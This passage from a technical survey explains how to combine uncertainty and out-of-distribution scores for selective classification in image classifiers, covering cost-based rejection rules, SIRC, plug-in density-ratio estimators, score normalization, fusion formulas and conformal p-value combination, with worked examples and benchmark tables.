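Even the sign of a score's shift can be hard to predict. In tests of models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers had lower reconstruction errors than the ID images, although they were OOD. House numbers are easier to denoise, and this outweighed the model's unfamiliarity with them. The best weight on such a reversed score can still be positive if the score is negatively correlated with the other. With $\Delta_J = 2$, $\Delta_R = -0.5$ and $\rho = -0.5$, the best weight on $Z_R$ is positive and the gap rises from 2 to 2.08, because the two scores' fluctuations on ID data partly cancel. Javid and colleagues observed this pattern in one pair of datasets, where a moderate weight on a reversed reconstruction error improved the AUROC.

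The theorem is about weighted sums, while the Neyman–Pearson lemma is about all orderings. The two agree when the score vectors are normally distributed with the same covariance on ID and OOD data. The logarithm of the density ratio is then

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{out}}(s)}{p_{\text{in}}(s)} = \Delta^\top C^{-1} s - \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top C^{-1}\Delta$$

which is a weighted sum with exactly the theorem's weights, plus a constant. No other ordering can then do better. If the OOD scores have a different spread, the best boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs is curved, and a weighted sum only approximates it.

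Javid and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts AUROC on 14 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using normal distributions to convert gaps into AUROCs. The average error across weights was about 0.037. This is slightly more than the AUROC lost by using equal weights in the example with a correlation of 0.5, so the formula is only a rough guide to small differences. The formula also requires the OOD means, which aren't known when a detector is in use, so Javid and colleagues choose the weight by a separate rule that uses only ID data.

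Heng and Soh give a different justification for adding scores. If two scores are independent among correct predictions and also among wrong ones, the joint density ratio is the product of the separate ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. They combine a logit-based score with a distance in a sum with an adjustable weight, and report that their methods consistently beat existing baselines on image and language tasks. This argument requires each score to be the logarithm of its own ratio. Their lemma allows any monotone transformation, but adding raw ratios, for example, can order inputs differently from multiplying them.

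### Costs for errors and for unfamiliar inputs

A system that must withhold both ID errors and OOD inputs needs to weigh one against the other. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) weighs them by assigning costs to three outcomes. The cost is $c_{\text{in}}$ for withholding an ID input, $c_{\text{out}}$ for answering an OOD input, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ for answering an ID input wrongly. Correct answers and withheld OOD inputs have zero cost.

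The best decision for each input follows from comparing two costs. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ now be the densities of the inputs themselves. Withholding $x$ contributes

$$c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

to the total cost, while answering it contributes

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\,e(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the probability of error if the input is ID. The system should withhold the input when answering costs more. Dividing both sides by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and writing $r(x)$ for the density ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule: reject when

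$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,e(x) + c_{\text{out}}\,r(x) > c_{\text{in}}$$

Selective prediction and OOD detection are special cases. If $c_{\text{out}} = 0$, the rule depends only on the error probability and is the one Chow proposed for selective prediction in 1970. If $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, ID errors have zero weight, and the rule depends only on the density ratio.

Consider two new inputs. Input A is familiar but ambiguous, with an error probability of 0.45 and a density ratio of 0.01. Input B has a clear label if it is ID, with an error probability of 0.02, but its density is the same among OOD inputs as among ID inputs, so its ratio is 1. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$, the left side of the rule is:

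| $c_{\text{out}}$ | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.228 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.310 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.338 | 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.065 |

At the higher cost, both values exceed 0.2, so the system rejects both inputs, and B ranks higher. At the lower cost, A ranks higher and the system accepts B. The order changes when $c_{\text{out}}$ is about 0.24. The inputs are the same and the estimates are exact at both costs, so better uncertainty estimates can't determine which input should rank higher.

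One minus MSP can't replace this rule, even when the classifier's probabilities are perfect for ID data. Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, but some of the images it receives show foxes. For one image, the true probabilities are 0.45 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.10 for fox. For another, they are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. The classifier must divide all its probability between cat and dog, so its top probability is 0.50 for the first image and 0.90 for the second, which is probably a fox. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any threshold on MSP, there is a distribution with an unseen class for which the threshold makes different decisions from the best rule.

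The rule also assumes that every answer to an OOD input is a failure. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) distinguishes inputs from new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, from inputs that look different but still have one of its labels. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats may correctly label a painting of a cat. For inputs of the second kind, the term $c_{\text{out}}\,r(x)$ overstates the cost of answering, which should account for the probability of error on the shifted data.

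### One ordering or several

The rule determines which inputs to reject when the costs are fixed. Many users instead set a budget, which is the share of inputs that the system may reject, and Narasimhan and colleagues also start from one. The constants $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ then depend on the budget, the share of OOD inputs in the stream, and the user's own costs.

Ranking by expected cost avoids having to adjust the constants for every budget. If answering an ID input wrongly costs $a$ and answering an OOD input costs $b$, the expected cost of answering $x$ is

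$$a\,P(\text{ID}\mid x)\,e(x) + b\,P(\text{OOD}\mid x)$$

With a share $\pi$ of ID inputs in the stream, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,r(x)}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,r(x)}$$

A system that must answer a given share of all inputs should abstain on those with the highest expected cost, for the same reason that it should rank ID inputs by expected loss. The same ordering is therefore best at every coverage, if coverage counts ID and OOD inputs equally.

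Suppose both failures cost 1 and half of the inputs are OOD. Input B then has a 50% chance of being OOD, so its probability of failure is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.51. Input A's is 0.455. A third input, C, has an error probability of 0.60 and a density ratio of 0.01. Its probability of failure is 0.604, so it should rank highest. But with $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.3$, the left side of the rejection rule is 0.310 for B and 0.303 for C, which ranks B above C. The rule still makes the right decision at its own threshold, which here rejects every input with more than a 40% chance of failure, but it doesn't give the order in which to release inputs as the budget shrinks. Adding the raw density ratio can give unfamiliar inputs too much weight in a ranking because the ratio can grow without limit, while the probability of being OOD can't exceed 1.

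A different definition of coverage can make a single best ordering impossible. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, require the system to answer at least a share $t$ of ID inputs. Subject to that, they minimize a weighted sum of two rates: the error rate among the ID inputs it answers, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the share of OOD inputs it answers, with weight $\alpha$. They prove that the best selector thresholds

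$$e(x) + \frac{\alpha\, t}{1-\alpha}\,r(x)$$

when the loss is the error rate. (It may need to choose at random among inputs exactly at the threshold.) The formula is again a weighted sum of the error probability and the density ratio, but the weight on the ratio now depends on how many ID inputs the system must answer. The error rate divides the number of errors by the number of answered ID inputs, so each error matters more when the system answers fewer of them.

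That change can reverse the order of two inputs. With $\alpha = 0.5$, compare input A with an input D that has an error probability of 0.02 and a density ratio of 0.5. If the system must answer 95% of ID inputs, D scores 0.495 and A scores 0.460, so D ranks as more uncertain. At 80%, D scores 0.420 and A scores 0.458, so A ranks as more uncertain, and a fused score with fixed weights can't be best at both levels.

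### SIRC

Before anyone had derived these rules, Xia and Bouganis (2022) proposed SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), a formula for combining two scores, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They noticed that many OOD detectors improve on MSP by ranking misclassified ID inputs closer to correctly classified ones. This hurts a system that should also withhold wrong predictions on ID inputs, so they wanted to add information about OOD inputs without disturbing the softmax score's ordering of ID inputs.

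With both scores pointing upwards for more uncertainty, the formula is

$$s_{\text{SIRC}} = u_1\left(1 + e^{\,b\,(u_2 - a)}\right)$$

Here $u_1$ is a softmax score, either one minus MSP or predictive entropy, and $u_2$ is a score that helps to detect OOD inputs but not ID errors. The default settings place $a$ three standard deviations above the mean of $u_2$ on ID data and set $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which $u_2$ exceeds its ID mean, the formula becomes

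$$s_{\text{SIRC}} = u_1\left(1 + e^{\,z-3}\right)$$

At $z = 0$, the factor in brackets is 1.05, so a typical ID input keeps almost the same score. The factor is 2 at $z = 3$ and 8.4 at $z = 5$. An unusually low $u_2$ changes little because the factor can't fall below 1.

Xia and Bouganis tried two versions of $u_2$. One is the negative of the sum of the absolute feature values. The other, called the residual, is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the ID data. (This is not the same as the residual in *CORE*.) They tested SIRC on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with nine OOD datasets. Each AUROC below compares failures with correctly classified ID inputs, averaged over five training runs:

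| Score | Misclassified ID inputs | OOD inputs, average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One minus MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.901 | 0.918 |
| Residual alone | 0.476 | 0.585 |
| Energy, from the logits | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| ViM, a weighted sum of energy and the residual | 0.806 | 0.923 |
| SIRC, entropy with the residual | Less than 0.002 below entropy | 0.934 |

The residual was worse than chance on ID errors and weak on OOD inputs, but SIRC still benefited from it. Much of the gain came from particular datasets. On images of random noise, SIRC scored 0.990, compared with 0.905 for entropy alone. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual's AUROC was 0.381, so it usually ranked OOD images as more familiar than ID images. SIRC still scored 0.967 there, close to entropy's 0.969. ViM uses a weighted sum, so a misleadingly low residual can offset a high energy score.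 It scored 0.944, compared with 0.975 for energy alone.

The best method also depended on the costs and on the share of OOD inputs, as the theory predicts. One minus MSP did best when ID errors made up most of the risk. As OOD inputs became more common or more costly, SIRC did better. Energy and ViM beat one minus MSP on far-OOD images when OOD inputs were common enough, but never on images closer to the training classes.

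Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both show that SIRC isn't optimal in general. The best rules add an error probability to a density ratio, whereas SIRC multiplies its first score by a function of the second. A high density ratio is therefore enough to reject an input under the additive rule, but under SIRC the second score has to offset a small first score. For example, one minus MSP was 0.00003 at the point (4, −2) in the two-Gaussian plane. For SIRC to rank that point level with an ID input whose one minus MSP is 0.2 and whose second score is average, the point's $u_2$ would have to be about 12 standard deviations above the mean. The exponential makes this possible for very unusual inputs, but a confident prediction on a moderately unfamiliar input still ranks as trustworthy.

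### Plug-in estimators

Narasimhan and colleagues plug estimates of $e(x)$ and $r(x)$ into the optimal rule. Their simplest version needs only ID data. It estimates the error probability as one minus MSP, and the density ratio as the reciprocal of an existing score that is higher for ID inputs. They prove that if both estimates are close to the true quantities, the total cost is close to the minimum. They don't prove that an existing OOD score will be close to a density ratio, and there is no reason to expect most such scores to be. A score can order OOD inputs well and still have the wrong scale for adding to a probability.

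The other version learns the ratio from unlabelled inputs collected during deployment, which mix ID and OOD data. A second output of the network learns to distinguish ID training examples from this mixture. If the training sets are equally large and $m$ is the share of ID inputs in the mixture, the output estimates

$$\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = m + (1-m)\,r(x)$$

On inputs known to be purely ID, $r(x)$ is zero and the output should equal $m$. Averaging it over such inputs therefore gives an estimate of $m$, and rearranging the equation gives the ratio:

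$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x) - m}{1-m}$$

With $m = 0.1$ and an output of 0.6, for example, the estimated ratio is 0.56.

They compared these estimators with SIRC and other methods on streams with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. Answering on an OOD image cost 0.75, and an error on an ID image cost 0.25. They measured the area under the curve of average cost against the share of inputs withheld, so lower is better. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, one of the plug-in estimators had the lowest area in every test. When the mixture and the test used OOD images from the same dataset, the learned ratio was best on five of seven datasets, even though only 10% of the mixture was OOD. When they used different datasets, learning from the mixture's OOD images was often less useful than using only ID data, as the P and Q example would lead us to expect. An estimator that used only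 ID data was best in seven of these ten tests.

The results on ImageNet, where all methods used only ID data, were less favourable:

| OOD dataset | One minus MSP | SIRC, feature sum | Plug-in, feature sum | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
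| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The plug-in estimator with the residual was the best method on five of the eight OOD datasets and worse than one minus MSP on the other three. The version that used the sum of absolute feature values was worse than one minus MSP on all eight, whereas SIRC combined the same sum with MSP and stayed close to that baseline. The plug-in estimators have the optimal form, but a poor estimate of the ratio can lower performance more in a sum than in SIRC, where an uninformative second score leaves the first almost unchanged.

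### What ID data can't reveal

Better estimators can't fully solve this problem if they use only ID data. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn a nearly optimal selector for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions from ID examples alone, however many it gets. The only exception is the trivial case where there is just one selector to choose from.

This is because the same ID data are compatible with any OOD data. Suppose an algorithm returns a selector that answers 95% of ID inputs. OOD inputs might come entirely from a small region that this selector accepts. A different selector could have rejected that region and still answered nearly as many ID inputs, but the ID data do not distinguish it from other regions the selector accepts. More ID examples improve the estimates of $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $e(x)$ but provide no information about $p_{\text{out}}(x)$.

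Franc and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for an efficient learning algorithm that uses only ID data and assumes nothing about the distributions. The condition about assumptions matters because the theorem concerns the worst case, and real OOD inputs are often unusual in ways that existing scores detect. SIRC improved on softmax scores for most of its OOD datasets without using any OOD examples. Its second score relies on an assumption about what OOD features look like, and the colonoscopy images show that this assumption can be false.

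The alternative is to collect some OOD data. Franc and colleagues propose POSCOD, which learns the density ratio from ID examples and an unlabelled mixture, much like the learned estimator above. In their experiments, it outperformed SIRC and existing OOD detectors. Recording inputs from a running system is an easy way to obtain such a mixture, but the system then has to run before it has a good selector. The learned ratio also reflects only the OOD inputs that have already arrived.

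## Putting scores on a common scale and adding them

Most practical detectors have neither OOD examples nor a learned density ratio. They put existing scores on a common scale using ID data, then add or multiply them.

### Why raw scores can't be added

A sum of raw scores mostly follows whichever score has the largest spread. Yang and colleagues combine two scores in *CORE*. One is the energy score, $-\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$, which is high when the logits $\ell_c$ are low. The other is the negative of the cosine similarity between an input's residual and the typical residual of its predicted class. The energy score typically has a magnitude between 5 and 30, while a cosine is always between −1 and 1.

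In this invented example, energy has mean −20 and standard deviation 3 on ID data, and the residual score has mean −0.7 and standard deviation 0.2:

| Input | Energy score | Residual score | Raw sum | Standardized scores | Standardized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −0.8 | −20.8 | 0, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −23 | 0.5 | −22.5 | −1, 6 | 5 |

B's residual is six standard deviations from normal, but the raw sum ranks B as more trustworthy than A because of a small difference in energy.

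The same thing happens in real data, though the effect is smaller. Across five combinations of network and training set, energy alone averaged an AUROC of 0.806. Adding the raw residual score raised the average to 0.821, while adding the standardized version instead raised it to 0.849, so the raw score gave about a third of the improvement that the standardized one did.

### Z-scores and min–max scaling

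Z-scoring measures how many standard deviations a score lies above its ID mean. If $\nu$ and $\tau$ are the mean and standard deviation on a calibration set, the standardized score is

$$c(x) = \frac{s(x) - \nu}{\tau}$$

Min–max scaling instead maps the lowest calibration score to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$m(x) = \frac{s(x) - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Neither rescaling changes how a score orders inputs on its own. OOD inputs can score above 1 on the min–max scale, and those scores shouldn't be capped at 1.

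A single outlier can distort both min–max scaling and z-scoring. Suppose 999 calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one is 100. Min–max scaling squeezes the 999 into a hundredth of the range, so the score has little effect on a sum. Z-scoring is less affected, but the outlier still makes the standard deviation about 11 times larger.

Neither method corrects skew or heavy tails. In the two-Gaussian plane, the squared distance from an ID point to its own class centre has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. About 1.8% of ID points score more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.13% for a normal distribution. A standardized value of 3 on this score is therefore much weaker evidence than a 3 on a normally distributed score.

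Taking the square root of the squared distance before standardizing changes the sum again. The point (4, −2), with a squared distance of 30.4, is 14.2 standard deviations above the mean if we standardize the squared distance, but only 6.5 if we standardize the distance itself. To remove such differences, we have to change the shape of the score's distribution, for example by replacing each score with the share of ID inputs that score at least as high, as *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) does.

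Yang and colleagues found that min–max scaling, with an average AUROC of 0.847, did almost as well as z-scoring. They conclude that normalization matters but the choice of method doesn't. This may not hold for scores with heavier tails, since one of their two scores is a logarithm and the other is bounded.

### Sums, maxima and products

In a weighted sum $c_1 + \beta c_2$, a rise of one standard deviation in the second score always counts as much as a rise of $\beta$ standard deviations in the first. This is true everywhere on the scale, so a rise from 0 to 1, which is ordinary ID variation, counts as much as a rise from 9 to 10. The best weights also depend on where the OOD inputs lie, so no fixed $\beta$ can suit every kind of shift. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes this argument against fixed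 weights in general.

Other formulas trade the scores off differently. Consider one input with standardized scores (4, 0) and another with (2, 2):

| Rule | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum | 4 | 2 |
| Product | 0 | 4 |

The maximum works better for failures that raise one score a lot, such as a confident prediction far from the training data, while the sum works better for failures that raise several scores moderately. For example, if two scores are independent and standard normal on ID data, flagging 5% of ID inputs requires a threshold of 2.33 for the sum and 1.95 for the maximum. An input with scores of 1.5 and 1.5 exceeds only the sum's threshold, and one with scores of 2.2 and 0 exceeds only the maximum's. With ten such scores, the thresholds are 5.20 and 2.57, so the sum misses an input with one score at 4 and the rest at 0, which the maximum flags.

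*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) uses a compromise. It divides each score by its 99th percentile on normal images, then computes

$$S = \Big(\sum_b \hat s_b^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $\hat s_b$ are the scaled scores. With $p = 1$ this is the sum, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. The paper uses $p = 6$, which gives (4, 0) a value of 4 and (2, 2) a value of 2.2, so it is already close to the maximum.

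The product favours inputs on which all scores agree, but it doesn't work with z-scores because they can be negative. An unusually trustworthy input at (−2, −2) has a product of 4, the same as an unusually uncertain one at (2, 2). Products need positive scores, and their order depends on where each scale has its zero. It doesn't depend on units, since doubling one score for every input doubles every product. With sums, adding a constant to one score leaves the order unchanged, but doubling that score doubles its weight. This may help explain a result in *Catalyst* (2026), which adjusts an OOD score with a second cue by either multiplying or adding. The two methods reached similar peak performance, but addition was more sensitive to its settings.

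### A fixed weight

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) introduces a score designed to be added to other scores. Shin and Kim argue that existing scores catch far-OOD images well but miss near-OOD images, because these activate a class's typical features much as real members of the class do. Their score $z$ is therefore meant to detect unusual patterns within those features.

To compute it, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each class, they take the 16 directions that its training images use most and fit a Gaussian to the images' coordinates along them. The score $z$ of a new image is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of its predicted class in these 16 dimensions. They then standardize $z$ and an existing score $A$ on correctly classified ID images and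 add them:

$$S(x) = c_A(x) + 0.5\,c_z(x)$$

They set the weight to 0.5 in advance, without tuning it, to favour the established detector. With this weight, (4, 0) scores 4 and (2, 2) scores 3, so the two no longer tie.

Shin and Kim tested 18 existing scores on seven networks trained on ImageNet. Adding $z$ raised the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16:

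| Existing score | Near-OOD, alone | Near-OOD, with $z$ | Far-OOD, alone | Far-OOD, with $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus MSP | 0.735 | 0.781 | 0.860 | 0.884 |
| Energy | 0.624 | 0.733 | 0.790 | 0.859 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.739 | 0.786 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| MDS++, a Mahalanobis score on features of length one | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.933 | 0.923 |
| ASH, which prunes features before computing logits | 0.532 | 0.705 | 0.516 | 0.722 |

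The weakest scores improved the most, and almost any useful addition would help them. ASH improved by 0.173 on near-OOD images but was still worse than one minus MSP alone.

Adding $z$ to a strong score improves near-OOD detection but worsens far-OOD detection. For MDS++, it raised the AUROC by 0.012 on near-OOD images and lowered it by 0.010 on far-OOD images. If we weight the two AUROCs by importance, adding $z$ helps only when near-OOD images get more than about 46% of the weight. The far-OOD losses came mostly from Textures, where $z$ alone had an AUROC of only about 0.74 to 0.78 on the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. For each of these networks, adding $z$ helped nine of the 18 scores on Textures and hurt the other nine. No loss on any dataset exceeded about 0.018.

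Changing the weight shifts the balance between near-OOD and far-OOD performance. With MDS++ as the existing score, far-OOD performance typically peaked at a weight of about 0.25 and then declined. Near-OOD performance levelled off at about 0.5 on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T but kept rising on ResNet-50. A weight of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable default, though it is usually too high for the best far-OOD performance and too low for the best near-OOD performance on ResNet-50.

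Adding any second detector might have helped, so Shin and Kim also replaced $z$ with each of six strong existing scores. These raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.017 to 0.049 on average, depending on the network. The gain from $z$ was larger on every network, by 0.002 to 0.030. Both gains are measured against the first score alone, so they don't show that combining two scores beats using the better one alone.

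### Weights that change with the input

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, let the weights depend on which score is most unusual for the input. They use three scores from one classifier:

- The energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit.
- A boundary score, which is high when a small change in the features would erase the top class's lead over the next four.
- A consistency score, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped.

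They standardize each score on up to 5,000 ID images and compute how far it exceeds a threshold $\kappa_j$:

$$r_j = \max(0,\, c_j - \kappa_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_j/0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/0.6}}, \qquad S = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

The threshold is the 90th percentile of in-distribution scores for energy and the 70th for the other two. When no score exceeds its threshold, the weights are equal.

If the standardized scores are normally distributed on ID data, the thresholds are about 1.28, 0.52 and 0.52. For an input with scores (4, 0, 0), energy then receives 98% of the weight and the fused score is 3.92. For an input with scores (0, 2, 2), the fused score is 1.92. A plain average is 1.33 for both inputs, so the changing weights make the rule behave more like taking the maximum.

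They can also make an input look more trustworthy when one of its uncertainty scores rises. If the first input's boundary score rises from 0 to 3, its fused score falls from 3.92 to 3.58, because weight moves from the energy score of 4 to the smaller boundary score.

Gursoy and Mansard compared this rule with equal weights on four networks trained on ImageNet. On ordinary OOD images, equal weights were slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.829 against 0.827. On ID images that ten attacks had altered to fool the classifier, the rule scored 0.658 and equal weights 0.619. An attack can push one score far from normal and leave the others alone, and the rule was designed for this case. But these attacks didn't target the detector, and Gursoy and Mansard report that the detector is not robust to attacks that do.

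It is less clear that combining these three scores helps on ordinary OOD images. Seven of the 15 existing detectors compared had a higher average AUROC than TriScore, and the best reached 0.871. The paper reports an AUROC for the boundary score alone of 0.845 in one ablation table and 0.768 in another, a gap too large to come only from averaging the datasets differently. If the first figure is right, the boundary score did better alone than combined with the other two.

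The choice of scores also mattered under attack. Gursoy and Mansard combined one minus MSP, a generalized entropy and the nearest-neighbour distance by rank, and reached an average AUROC of 0.668. This is higher than TriScore's average, but the AUROC on the worst network was lower (0.611 against 0.621), and the method has to search a stored bank of training features. They report only the best of three ways to combine these scores, which biases the result upward somewhat.

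### Multiplying confidences

An earlier method, NNGuide, multiplies. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) starts with a confidence $B(x)$, such as energy without the minus sign, and multiplies it by a guidance term:

$$B(x) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i)\cos\big(f(x), f(x_i)\big)$$

The $x_i$ are the training examples with the highest similarity to $x$, after scaling each similarity by the example's own confidence. A lower result means more uncertainty.

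A product of two uncertainty scores is high only if both are high, whereas a product of two confidences is low if either is close to zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so NNGuide also has a fixed trade-off between its two scores, but it applies to proportional changes, so that halving the similarity cancels a doubling of the confidence.

Suppose all neighbours are equally confident, so we can ignore that factor and multiply each input's confidence by its similarity. Two inputs with a confidence of 20 and similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 score 18 and 10, so the guidance separates inputs that energy alone would tie. But an unfamiliar input with a confidence of 40 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 20 and looks the most trustworthy. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) identifies this weakness. Energy grows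 with the length of the feature vector, while cosine similarity depends only on its direction, so an input with a long enough vector can score highly despite a low similarity.

Later tests of NNGuide gave mixed results. Shin and Kim found that with ResNet-50 it improved on energy, from 0.759 to 0.775 on near-OOD images and from 0.895 to 0.946 on far-OOD images. With ViT-B/16 it was worse than energy on both, scoring 0.573 on near-OOD images and 0.743 on far-OOD images.

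### Scores drawn from the same features

Yang and colleagues criticize NNGuide and *COMBOOD* (2026), which combines a nearest-neighbour distance with a Mahalanobis distance. Both methods take their two scores from the same full feature vector, so a problem with the features should degrade both scores together. CORE is meant to avoid this by taking confidence from the logits and familiarity from the residual, then adding the two z-scores with equal weight. The average AUROCs over eight OOD datasets were:

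| Network and ID data | Energy | Residual | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | NNGuide | COMBOOD | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.815 | 0.663 | 0.815 | 0.877 | 0.821 |
| WRN-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.775 | 0.790 | 0.851 | 0.808 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.859 | 0.767 | 0.867 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.448 | 0.772 | 0.800 | 0.712 | 0.843 |
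| Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.836 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.907 |

The criticism fits NNGuide on ResNet-18, where its two signals had a correlation of 0.75 and their product did no better than the nearest-neighbour distance alone. On ResNet-50, however, the product beat the energy score by 0.039, so combining signals that share features can still help.

The evidence on COMBOOD points to a different problem, in which one bad score spoils a usable one rather than both degrading together. On ViT-B/16, the nearest-neighbour distance failed while the Mahalanobis score still worked, and combining them did worse than using the Mahalanobis score alone. The nearest-neighbour distance and COMBOOD both recovered when they could use all the training images instead of about 1%, with COMBOOD rising from 0.712 to 0.837, close to CORE's 0.851. On both CIFAR-100 networks, COMBOOD was the best method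 in the comparison.

CORE only partly avoids this problem. Its energy score uses the logits of every class, and the other classes' logits depend partly on the residual. On ID data, the correlation between the two signals was below 0.1 in three settings, but 0.32 on ResNet-50 and 0.49 on WRN-40-2. Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's weakest ranking, third place, to the high correlation on WRN-40-2. Yet CORE's gain over its better component was largest on that network, at 0.036, so low correlation can't fully explain its success.

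In their comparison of formulas, the sum did best, with an average of 0.849, against 0.838 for the soft maximum of uncertainty and 0.827 for the minimum. They call the last two "softmin" and "max" because their scores are higher for ID inputs. The weights mattered less, and the average stayed at 0.841 or above for any weight on energy between 30% and 70%.

Another way to avoid relying on one feature vector is to use several layers of the network. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) compare an image with the average features of each class at several layers, keep the highest cosine similarity at each layer, and average these with equal weights. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this reached an average AUROC of 0.950, against 0.917 for NNGuide. The method skips standardization because cosine similarities have the same range at every layer, but their spread can still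 differ. If similarities vary between 0.95 and 0.99 at one layer and between 0.2 and 0.9 at another, the second layer mostly determines the order.

Averages also hide cases where adding a score makes detection worse. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, energy alone detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.774 for CORE. The residual is less useful when the images are this similar, but an equal-weight sum still counts it as much as energy.

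## Combining scores as p-values

Standardizing scores doesn't give their distributions the same shape. Statisticians who pool the results of several studies avoid this problem by first converting each result to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. A detector can convert uncertainty scores in the same way, with the null hypothesis that the input is ID.

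### From a score to a p-value

Suppose that a calibration set contains $n$ inputs and that a new input has score $s$. Its conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration inputs with a score of at least } s}{n+1}$$

The extra 1 in each line counts the new input. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that all $n+1$ inputs were equally likely to arrive in any order, its score is equally likely to take any rank among them. With 999 calibration inputs, a new ID input's score has a 5% chance of being among the 50 highest of the 1,000, so its p-value has a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less.

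*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) calls this step quantile normalization. It leaves out the two 1s, so an input whose score is more extreme than every calibration score gets a p-value of zero. In any rule that takes logarithms, one such p-value makes the fused score infinite.

A p-value depends only on ranks, so a score's units, skew and heavy tails don't affect it. For example, the point (4, −2) in the two-Gaussian plane has the same p-value whether or not we square its distance.

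Converting scores to p-values loses detail at the extremes. At most about one ID point in four million lies as far from the nearest class centre as (4, −2). But 999 calibration inputs can't give a p-value below 1/1000, so this point gets 0.001, as does any input just above the highest calibration score. These ties barely affect the AUROC of a single score, since only about 0.1% of ID inputs share the lowest p-value. They matter more when scores are combined, because they limit how far one very high score can outweigh several low ones.

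Points with the same p-value under different scores can also have different chances of failure. In the two-Gaussian plane, the classifier is wrong on almost half of the 5% of ID points with the lowest MSP, but it is often right on the 5% with the highest Mahalanobis scores. Both groups get the same range of p-values because their scores are equally rare among ID points.

### Five rules

Let $p_1, \dots, p_K$ be an input's p-values on $K$ scores, let $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(K)}$ be the same values in increasing order, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Five common rules are:

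| Rule | Formula | More anomalous when |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | $-2\sum_j \ln p_j$ | High |
| Stouffer | $\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_j \Phi^{-1}(1-p_j)$ | High |
| Bonferroni | $K\min_j p_j$ | Low |
| Simes | $\min_j K\,p_{(j)}/j$ | Low |
| Cauchy | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \tan\big((\tfrac12 - p_j)\pi\big)$ | High |

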